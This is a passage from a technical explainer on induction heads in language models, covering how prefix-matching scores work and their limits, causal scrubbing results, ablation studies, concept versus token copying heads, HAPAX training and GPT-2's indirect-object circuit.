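| anchor (position 6) | position 3 | river (position 4) | 0.4 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70. Some researchers leave out the last token, because the token that followed its earlier occurrence belongs to the second copy. Without it, the same head scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which applies the score to speech recognition, also leaves it out. The choice hardly matters at the usual length of 50 tokens.

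Short sequences also inflate the score of a head that does no matching. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.21 on these six tokens but only about 0.014 with N = 50.

The prefix-matching score tests the QK circuit. Olsson and colleagues tested the OV circuit separately, on 25 random tokens without a repeat. They computed the head's direct effect on the logits, subtracted the mean and kept only the increases. They compared the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sequence. On their scale, a score of 1 means the head raises only the logit of the token it attends to, and −1 means it raises only the logits of other tokens.

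A head that does well on one test can do badly on the other. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports both scores, with a slightly different copying measure, for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the about 51 heads in the top 5% for each score, only seven are in both groups. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a measure based on prefix matching alone identified those examples less well than one that included what the head writes.

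### What a high score leaves open

A high prefix-matching score is good evidence that a head matches tokens it could not have learned as a pair. Any sequence of distinct random tokens can be turned into any other by replacing tokens one for one, so averaging over many sequences tests whether the head's attention stays the same across a wide range of content. But a head could score 0.7 by matching moderately well on all tokens, or by matching almost perfectly on most tokens and not at all on the rest, for instance if it works better on common tokens than on rare ones.

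A head's score on repeated random tokens does not show how much the head matters in ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far heads depart from their predicted average behaviour on individual occurrences of a token. The induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads on natural text, but four of them showed the largest increases of any heads on repeated text. The paper attributes this difference to how rarely natural text contains the repetition that these heads respond to.

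A high score also doesn't mean that the head does only induction. In GPT-2 small, four heads from the indirect-object circuit are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. Two of them copy the right name to the output, while the other two act earlier in the circuit and influence the copying heads through an intermediate group. The scores don't reflect this difference. A head might also do something more complicated in natural text and use simple induction on random tokens because they contain no other useful pattern.

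A low score is even less informative. Duplicate-token heads also match tokens, but they score low because they attend to the earlier occurrence itself and not to the token after it. Researchers in a programme run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the distant context that individual heads in GPT-2 small receive with text from another document, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads were very sensitive to the replacement although they scored low on random tokens, and the researchers did not know what these heads were doing.

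A head's score on repeated random tokens measures its behaviour, which several mechanisms could produce. In models that store position in the residual stream, a head could obtain the position of the current token's earlier occurrence and attend to the next position, without any previous-token head. The literature therefore uses "induction head" both for a head in the two-head circuit (the mechanistic sense) and for any head that does well on repeated random tokens (the behavioural sense). Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, adopt the behavioural sense and acknowledge that a true induction head would need mechanistic verification.

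### Causal scrubbing of the two-head account

Redwood Research tested the mechanism itself with a method called causal scrubbing. The researcher states a hypothesis about which information a component needs, then replaces everything else with values from a run on another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should not get worse.

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. The Redwood researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first by inspecting attention on ordinary text. They then tested the model on web text, at tokens after which repetition tends to predict better than word-pair statistics. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160 at these tokens. When the induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. The researchers scored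 each hypothesis by how much of this difference it recovered:

loss recovered = (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

Here L is the loss after scrubbing. The first hypothesis was the textbook account, in which the induction heads' queries depend only on the embedding of the current token, their keys only on what the previous-token head reads from the token before, and their values only on the embedding of the attended token. Together, these claims recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

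| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys may also depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
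| Those three heads behave as if they attended only to the current position; previous-token head restricted again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Previous-token head behaves differently around certain tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

With the largest gain, 27 points, the basic rule stays the same. The induction heads still compare the current token with the one before the attended position, but they receive information about these tokens through more heads than in the textbook account. The next gain changes the rule, because an induction head that uses three tokens can match a longer string, as in X A B … X A. The 91% result comes from letting four heads run normally without explaining what they do, so it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers therefore went on to a more specific hypothesis, which recovered less.

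The last row is also relevant to content-independence, because the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token, and some of the exceptions depend on which tokens are present. For example, in "I've" it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Its attention also changes after "a" and "an", after quotation marks, and at the tokens "to" and ".". Including a crude version of these exceptions raised the recovered loss from 86% to 89%. One of the heads that attend to copies of the current token also attended from "GOP" to earlier mentions of "Democratic" and "Party", so even in this small model the inputs to induction depend partly on particular words and their associations.

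Induction heads match and copy arbitrary tokens, as the textbook account says, but in natural text they use longer stretches of context, more routes through the model, and a previous-token head whose attention varies with the words.

### How to read the recovered loss

Another test at Redwood Research suggested that the textbook account explains much more than a third of induction. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reported replacing the attention weights of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating it. Making an induction head attend only to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

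These figures are consistent with the 35%. Scherlis idealised where one head attends and left its other inputs and its OV circuit unchanged. Causal scrubbing restricted the queries, keys and values of both induction heads at once, and took anything outside the hypothesis from an unrelated text. The scrubbed heads therefore lost some information and received misleading information in its place. Miller and colleagues likewise got lower faithfulness scores from resampling than from averages.

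The percentage can also exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not a true fraction. Its denominator covers only the part of the loss that the induction heads affect on the selected tokens. When the researchers evaluated the same hypotheses on all tokens, the recovered share was lower. They nevertheless described the textbook hypothesis as "quite incorrect" for these heads. Some of the researchers behind the induction-head paper had guessed roughly the right figure when Redwood described the experiment to them.

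Even a high percentage of recovered loss under causal scrubbing would not have proved the hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such methods, points out that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose which inputs may replace one another. It does not intervene on the hypothesised algorithm and check that the model changes in the corresponding way. Recovered loss measures how well the model performs with restricted information, which is weaker evidence than a step-by-step match between the model and the algorithm.

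Nobody has carried out an equally detailed decomposition in a large model. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, writes that the exact circuit beyond toy models "remains elusive". He used a sequence of 64 random tokens shown twice, slightly shrank the vector of one token at the model's input, and measured how the vectors at later positions changed. By the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a strong response appeared 63 positions after the altered token, where the model has to predict that token again.

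In the early layers, the response was strongest 64 positions later, at the repeated token. The peak moved to 63 positions later mainly between about layers 15 and 20 of the model's 26. Over the whole model, attention layers and MLPs contributed almost equally to the signal. The shift was smooth in GPT-2-XL, but in Llama-3.2-3B the peak moved back and forth several times in the early layers. Luick's measure includes everything that amplifies or weakens the signal, so it doesn't show that MLPs perform the matching. Still, a single pair of heads is unlikely to account for induction in these models.

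### Ablating high-scoring heads in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova asked whether the heads that score highly on random tokens matter for tasks that use letters and real words. They computed prefix-matching scores for each head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, using 50 random tokens repeated four times. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored at least 0.3, and the highest score was 0.98.

They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, because heads in some layers may matter more for any task. They also used attention knockout, a more specific intervention that leaves a head in place but prevents it from attending to certain positions. In the word tasks, they blocked attention from each token to the tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of the same category. In the letter tasks, they blocked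 only attention involving labels, colons and line breaks.

The models had to learn each task from examples in the prompt. In one task, the label "Foo" marked letter sequences such as X H X H, and "Bar" marked random letters. In another, "Foo" marked a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels have no natural connection with either task, so the model could not guess them from their meaning. The accuracies with the top 3% of heads were as follows:

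| Model and task | Full model | High-scoring heads ablated | Pattern blocked in those heads | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
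| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, ablating about ten high-scoring heads, or about 1% of the total, reduced accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3% to 59.7%. Ablating random heads reduced it to 85.9%. Chance is 50% for tasks with two labels.

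Accuracy is insensitive to an ablation's effects near either end of its range. For the two-label word pairs, the 1% ablation in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 11.0 points with five examples but only 3.2 points with ten, when the full model was almost perfect. Accuracy also can't fall much when the model is already guessing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends log-probability because it still shows changes that accuracy doesn't.

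The same paper found that two ways of ablating a single head in GPT-2 small, applied at different points in the layer, gave almost unrelated results on a copying task. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. If Crosbie and Shutova's ablations had missed their targets in this way, however, ablating the high-scoring heads should have done no more damage than ablating random ones.

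The knockout results link the damage to where the heads attend. In Llama-3-8B, blocking the induction pattern caused most of the damage caused by removing the heads completely, except on the two-label word pairs, where it caused a little over half. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern caused more damage than removing the heads. This may be because attention weights must add up to one, so a blocked head attends elsewhere and may output something misleading, while a mean-ablated head outputs only its average. A control that blocked the same number of unrelated positions would help separate this effect from the loss of the induction pattern.

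The word tasks also require more than matching identical tokens. If the question was "mango shark", no other pair in the prompt combined "mango" with an animal, as "mango monkey" would, so the model had to use the fact that other fruits had preceded other animals. In one high-scoring head of Llama-3-8B, the last token of "grape" attended to tokens that had followed fruits earlier in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads perform a "fuzzy" version of prefix matching. This broader account means that the heads' attention can depend on meaning when the prompt provides it, which a random-token score cannot show. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that some heads copy both tokens and concepts. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary induction heads with symbolic ones, which handle abstract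 patterns.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. Ablating the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task about subjective and objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, it reduced the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference from ablating random heads. When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", the ablation lowered performance by around 20% on all three tasks where Llama-3-8B did better than chance, including hate-speech detection, while ablating random heads lowered it much less.

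These experiments show that some high-scoring heads are important for learning from examples, but they don't rule out mechanisms other than induction. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge this, and they ran the knockout experiments only on the artificial tasks. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites work by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute this kind of learning instead to function vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples demonstrate.

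### Different responses to the same repetition

Induction heads that pass this test may still follow different rules. When a random sequence appears only twice, each token in the second copy has only one earlier occurrence, so the test can't show which occurrence a head would use if there were several. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) examined a group of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III*, repeated seven times.

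One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also spread its attention but included the tokens around the expected ones. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order in the third repetition, the two heads that spread their attention almost stopped attending to it but continued to attend to the intact copies.

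In a further experiment, the prompt contained three scrambled versions of the phrase, each appearing three times, in mixed order. All three used the same tokens, so the current token alone was not enough to determine which earlier version was relevant. Most of the heads still attended more to tokens from the matching version. One of them attended equally to all versions during the first three phrases and more to the matching version afterwards. Saanum and Schulz suggest that an adaptive learning mechanism explains this, perhaps with a signal for prediction errors. A simpler possibility is that the head matches several tokens in a row, as in Redwood's model, and had few matching copies to attend to at the start of the prompt.

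These results complicate the simple rule, but they do not show that the heads depend on content, because scrambling a phrase changes its structure and the heads responded to that change. A test of content-independence would repeat the experiment with other words in the same arrangement and check whether each head kept its preference. The evidence is also limited to attention patterns in one model. Saanum and Schulz did not ablate the heads, so it is unclear how much the heads' preferences affect the model's predictions.

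### The objection that random tokens are unnatural

Random tokens are very unlike the human-written text that language models train on, so a head's behaviour on them may be weak evidence of its usual function. The test could also miss heads that perform induction in natural text but fail on random tokens. For example, Olsson and colleagues noticed that some heads that matched prefixes in real text had abnormally low scores on random tokens when the sequence didn't start with a special token.

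The objection that random tokens are unlike the training data is much stronger against a low score than against a high one. If a head matches tokens correctly in a sequence that no one would write, it doesn't need familiar word pairs or grammar. The test is meant to remove those, and any input without them will be unlike the training data. Dependence on content is only one of several possible explanations for a low score.

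Other evidence links the scores to the model's weights and to its behavior on ordinary text. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the copying and prefix-matching scores both correlate well with measures based on the weights. The copying measure uses only the weights, while the prefix-matching measure also uses an example text to identify previous-token heads. Tom Lieberum used Olsson and colleagues' definition to look for induction heads in public models and examined them on a passage from *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated. For one such head in GPT-2-XL and another in GPT-Neo-2.7B, almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the original. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by their scores on random tokens and found that ablating them impaired tasks made of English words and sentences.

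A test on repeated natural text would usefully supplement the one on random tokens. Natural text has grammar and meaning, and repeating it still gives the head something to match, although word statistics can then contribute to the prediction. If a head scores well on both tests, its result on random tokens probably isn't due to their being unnatural.

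## Copying of word meanings, which random tokens cannot show

A head that fails to copy repeated random tokens may still copy meaningful words. "Cardinals" may reach a model as two tokens, "card" and "inals", neither of which relates to birds or the Catholic Church. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes heads that copy such a word as a unit, and finds that they are mostly different from the heads that copy token by token. Random sequences contain no such units, so researchers who select heads by their scores on random tokens will tend to miss the heads that copy whole words.

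The paper takes its name from a theory that people read aloud by two routes, recognising familiar words as a whole and sounding out unfamiliar ones piece by piece. Some people with brain damage seem to lose the second route. They still understand written words, but may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". By analogy, the paper distinguishes concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word, from token induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

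### Scoring a head by what it promotes

A model has to combine "card" and "inals" into one meaning before it can use the word. To write the word again, it has to turn that meaning back into two tokens. The researchers reasoned that a head carrying the whole word should therefore promote both tokens, while a head that copies a single token should promote only "card". They tested one head at a time:

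1. Embed a multi-token word in a sequence of random tokens, and repeat the sequence up to the point where the word is due again.
2. Store the head's output at that point.
3. Run the model on a different sequence with the stored output in place of the head's own.
4. Measure how much the patch raises the probability of the word's first token at that position, and of its second token at the next position.

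They did the same with sequences made only of random tokens. This gives four measurements, of which they used two as scores:

| What the model has to copy | Rise for the token due next | Rise for the token after that |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token word | not a score, because either type of head could cause it | concept-copying score |
| Random tokens | token-copying score | not a score, but useful as a check |

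If c₂ is the second token of the word and r₁ is the random token due next, the two scores are

concept copying = P(c₂, head patched one position earlier) − P(c₂, no patch)

token copying = P(r₁, head patched) − P(r₁, no patch)

The check in the last cell matters because a head could promote "inals" by copying two tokens in a row, whatever they were. Such a head would also promote the second of two random tokens. The researchers found weaker effects on random tokens than on real words, which supports the view that concept heads don't just copy short lists.

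Even for real words, the effects are small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, which means that patching it raises the probability of the later token by about a tenth of a percentage point. Every other head scores at most about a tenth of that. These scores can be used to rank heads, but they don't show that a head matters for anything the model does.

### How far the two groups overlap

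The researchers scored the heads of four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. In Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, heads with higher concept-copying scores tended to have lower token-copying scores. In Llama-3-8b, the two scores were uncorrelated. Each model still had a few heads that ranked in the top 64 for both scores. With shorter lists of top heads, OLMo and Pythia each had more heads on both lists than either Llama model did.

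Token heads also tend to attend to the token that comes next, as induction heads do in the standard account, while concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the word they copy. For "cardinals", that is "inals", by which point the model has read the whole word. The prefix-matching score from the previous section counts only attention to the next token, so it would miss this behavior in concept heads. However, where a head attends predicts only roughly what it copies.

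### Removing each group in turn

To find out what the heads do, the researchers mean-ablated the top-ranked heads of each type, using averages over 1,024 documents of ordinary training text, and then gave the models lists of ten items. In the translation task, the model saw ten French words and the English for the first nine, and had to translate the tenth. In other tasks, it had to give synonyms or antonyms of English words, or copy the words exactly. In the nonsense task, each item was a meaningless string of tokens, which the model had to copy exactly.

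In Llama-2-7b, removing the token heads made copying of nonsense collapse much faster than the tasks based on meaning. Removing the concept heads made translation, synonyms and antonyms collapse but left nonsense copying intact. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was largest with about 80 concept heads removed, or about 8% of the model's heads. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because a model can copy "windowpane" either by its meaning or by its tokens.

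Each ablation serves as a control for the other. If removing any 80 heads disrupted the model in general, it should have impaired nonsense copying too. This control is stronger than a comparison with random heads in one respect, because the heads in both groups have some measured effect on copying. But unlike Crosbie and Shutova's comparison with random heads, it doesn't match the groups by layer.

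The split was less clean in the other models:

| Model | Correlation of the two scores | Departure from the clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | none | capitalising words appears to use both groups |
| OLMo-2-7b | negative | removing concept heads also damages nonsense copying |
| Pythia-6.9b | negative | removing token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms |

Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b hurt translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones, possibly because a token head can also carry the meaning of a single-token word. The difference between concept heads and token heads was clearest for words of two or three tokens.

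Removing the top 32 token heads also changed how the models continued ordinary text. Given a long literary sentence to copy, Llama-2-7b normally repeated it word for word. Without those heads, it wrote a shorter version with the same meaning, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b replaced a loop in a piece of Python code with an equivalent one-line expression, and was the only one of the four models whose rewritten code was correct. Pythia paraphrased poorly with 32 heads removed, but copied more faithfully with only 16 removed.

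These examples fit the idea that the concept route takes over when the token route is missing, but each is a single illustration. Without their token heads, OLMo and Pythia reproduced none of the words on one English list, so the remaining heads do not always make up for the loss.

### A meaning that can change language

Removing attention heads can lower translation accuracy even if those heads didn't carry the word's meaning. Translation also depends on function vector heads, which carry information about which task to perform, so removing them lowers accuracy too. The top concept head is also the top function vector head in both Llama models, and concept and function vector scores are weakly correlated in all four models.

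Patching separates the two roles. In one experiment, Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. The researchers took the outputs of its concept heads and inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with about 80 heads, the same number that most clearly separated translation from nonsense copying.

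The researchers got the reverse result with function vector heads. When they patched these heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. This didn't work for every pair of prompts. The model didn't answer in Italian when they patched the heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the Japanese-Chinese one.

The results complicate the idea of ignoring content, because content includes both which tokens appear and what they mean. A concept head's output seems to depend strongly on a word's meaning and much less on its language. Patching such a head should therefore have little effect between prompts that contain the same word in two languages, and a large effect between prompts that contain words with different meanings. A test with random tokens changes both the tokens and their meaning, so it can't distinguish dependence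 on one from dependence on the other.

### Failure because of what a head does

Concept heads probably score low on purely random tokens because their function is to copy word meanings, and these sequences give them nothing to copy. A low score may instead mean that the input is too unnatural for a head that works well in real sentences, but that explanation is less convincing here. The prompts that reveal concept heads are also unnatural, since they consist mostly of random tokens with one real word inserted, and the heads still respond to that word.

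Concept heads may still follow a general rule within a narrower range. If "windowpanes" replaces "cardinals", a concept head may well attend to the end of the new word and copy its meaning. Its attention could therefore be content-independent across replacements that are all real words, but it isn't once the set includes nonsense. High average scores over many words make the narrower claim plausible but don't establish it, since a head could handle names well and common nouns badly. One could test the claim by replacing words with others of the same token length and checking the attention for each pair.

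This limits what the random-token test can show about induction heads. Token heads copy arbitrary tokens, and copying nonsense depends on them. But other heads copy too, and in Llama-2-7b, at least, the meaning-based tasks depend much more on heads that this test would mostly rank low. Someone who used prefix-matching scores to list that model's "copying heads", and then tested those heads on translation, might conclude that translation hardly involves copying from the prompt.

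### Training a model with little reason to copy

The ablations were done on trained models, in which both routes had developed together. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, to test whether a model can learn tasks from examples in its prompt when training does little to encourage token-by-token copying.

Their training method, HAPAX, takes its name from the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. A language model normally learns by predicting every token of its training text and adjusting its weights according to the loss. HAPAX leaves out the loss for any token that an induction head could have predicted. If "public static" has already appeared in the text and appears again, the model still reads the second "static", but its prediction there doesn't count. In symbols, position j drops out if

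(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier position i

and the training loss is the average over the set U of remaining positions:

L = −(1/|U|) · Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed over t in U

The rule keeps the second "public" unless the token before it also matches, because without that match an induction head would have no earlier pair to use. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. A stricter version treated two tokens as the same if their embeddings were similar, so that "National" with and without a leading space would match. This version excluded 52.5%.

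Şahin and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters under each rule, and one in the standard way. They tested the models on 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens shown twice, asking for the last token of the second copy. By the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than with standard training, and 89% lower with the stricter version.

A model might copy badly just because it had fewer tokens to learn from. The researchers therefore trained another model with the same number of positions excluded at random. After 5,000 training steps, it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's poor copying at that stage clearly came from which tokens were excluded. The control run stopped there, while the main runs continued to 19,900 steps. If the standard model stayed near 94%, a fall of 66% leaves HAPAX at roughly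 30%, so it must have recovered some ability to copy later in training.

The HAPAX model also had fewer heads that looked like induction heads. In the standard model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model attended where an induction head would but lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the standard model.

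In an earlier attempt, the researchers added a penalty to the loss for attention that matched the induction pattern. Prefix-matching scores on random tokens fell, but the model still learned to repeat such tokens. Its heads had learned to attend one position away from the usual one and get the information there. Heads that copy arbitrary tokens well can therefore have low prefix-matching scores, as can heads that copy meanings.

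### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

To see what the loss of copying cost, Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that ask for a new answer, such as the capital of Egypt after examples with Greece and China. They gave five examples in each prompt. In some tasks there are so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples anyway. In a second version, they therefore chose examples with other answers. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

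| Type of task | Standard training | HAPAX | Standard training, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
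| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX did about as well as standard training in the ordinary version and better in the second. In the ordinary version, 22 tasks showed a statistically significant difference, and HAPAX was ahead on 13 of them. In the second, it was ahead on 26 of 28. HAPAX's average was lower in the ordinary version only because of the three classification tasks. Without them, HAPAX would average 20.4% and standard training 18.8%.

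The second version is not quite an even comparison of the two models. In a sentiment task with only two labels, keeping the right label out of the examples means that every example has the wrong one, which lowers the accuracy of a model that tends to copy labels. The standard model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, which reflects its tendency to copy more than its ability to classify sentiment. The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence because their results hardly changed between the versions. On putting verbs into the past tense, HAPAX scored 78.2% and the standard model 55.3% in both versions.

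These results don't show that copying gets in the way of other learning, because HAPAX averages the loss over fewer tokens. Each remaining token therefore has more weight, and the model gets more practice on exactly the predictions that copying can't solve. The stricter version of HAPAX, which excludes over half the tokens, scored only 10.9% overall on the ordinary test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. Its 7.9% on translation was the best of the three models, but all three did poorly. The main results come from one training run per method, although two further runs and a larger, 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

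On tasks that require copying, such as picking the first of three listed words, HAPAX did far worse, scoring 19.1% against 94.9%. This helps reconcile the experiment with Crosbie and Shutova's finding that removing high-scoring induction heads makes models much worse at learning from examples. In their tasks, the answer was a label that normally appeared in the prompt, so copying could help directly, and HAPAX lost most on this kind of task. Their ablation also shows what a trained model relies on, whereas HAPAX shows what a model can learn under different training.

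Concept heads still developed under HAPAX, with a range of scores similar to the standard model's. The training gave no credit for predicting "inals" after a second "card", but the model still had to predict the first token of a word that came up again in a new context, and a head that carries the meanings of earlier words could help with that. Function vector heads also developed, and removing them hurt performance on the tasks that need a new answer.

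### Two routes or a continuum

The two types of head may be the ends of a continuum. Every model in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* had heads that ranked high on both scores, and in Pythia, removing the token heads also hurt performance on the tasks based on meaning. The researchers had no good explanation for Pythia's results, but suggested that its two functions may be partly fused because it was trained on far less text than the other models (0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion). In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found a head that scored high on random tokens but whose attention followed categories such as fruit, so it would be hard to assign to either type.

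Even if heads varied smoothly from copying tokens to copying meanings, the top 80 on each score would still come from opposite ends, and removing them would still harm different tasks. The opposite damage from the two ablations therefore doesn't show that separate heads do the two kinds of copying. HAPAX is stronger evidence that the two functions are separate, since it greatly reduced token copying and left the concept scores largely unchanged. But it shows only that concept copying can develop without much token copying, and individual heads in an ordinary model may still do both. To find out how common such heads are, one could remove heads with middling scores on both measures and see whether nonsense copying and translation both get worse.

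## Swapped names and changed sentences in the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using one of the most tested circuits in language models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the circuit as 26 attention heads that together find the repeated name and output the other one. This description has held up well when researchers change the names, but less well when they change the rest of the sentence. Some of the heads also do similar work in text without any names.

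### From the repeated name to the answer

The circuit is supposed to find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It has seven classes of heads. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Behaviour on the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | at "went", attend to the first "John" |
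| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | at the final "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
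| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | most of them copy names when the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it. Wang and colleagues identified these four heads by path patching, working backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced the output it sends to the value inputs of the S-inhibition heads with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Each replacement significantly reduced the logit difference.

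An induction head normally promotes the token it attends to, but here that token is "went", which is not the answer. Its output seems to point to the position of the first "John", although Wang and colleagues did not work out how. The induction heads depend on the two previous-token heads, which had the main effect on their keys at "went".

The four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, who does the giving) bring this information to the end of the sentence. At the final "to", their average attention weight on the second "John" is 0.51. Patching the path from any one of them to the name movers' queries clearly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

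The name movers then write the answer. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from each head to the logits, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the large drops. These heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Across 500 sentences, the more weight they gave a name, the more they tended to raise its logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

### What random names establish

GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences with randomly chosen names, so its success can't depend on a few familiar names. The circuit can't depend on them either, because Wang and colleagues also averaged the patching results over random names, and a head that worked only for "Mary" would hardly have affected those averages.

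Testing the circuit with random names doesn't show whether it needs names at all, or whether it needs the test's 15 sentence templates. Every template joins two names with "and", repeats one of them and ends in "to", so the evidence doesn't cover a sentence about two companies, or one that introduces its two people in separate clauses.

The copy score also measures less than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, applied a name mover's OV matrix to it, and converted the result into logits. The score is the share of names that appeared among their own top five tokens, which was above 95%. This calculation simulates a head that attends perfectly to the name, so it tests only the OV circuit. It also used only names as inputs, so it doesn't test whether the head can copy other words, such as "table".

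### The same heads on random tokens

Wang and colleagues tested several of the heads outside this task by running GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens shown twice. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after that earlier occurrence, and among the 20 heads that contributed most to the next-token prediction. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token.

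These heads therefore attend as they do in the Mary and John sentence even without names or grammar. Most of the regular and backup name movers also raised the logit of the expected next token, and the negative name movers lowered it. This suggests that the tokens they copy needn't be names, although a copy score for other words would be more direct evidence.

The random-token tests include no comparable check of the S-inhibition heads, which connect the two ends of the chain. The three attention scores measure how much a head attends to a repeat, to the token after a repeat, and to the previous token, and S-inhibition heads do none of these. The results support the claims about individual heads, but they don't show that the whole circuit could choose between two words that aren't names.

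### Head 0.10

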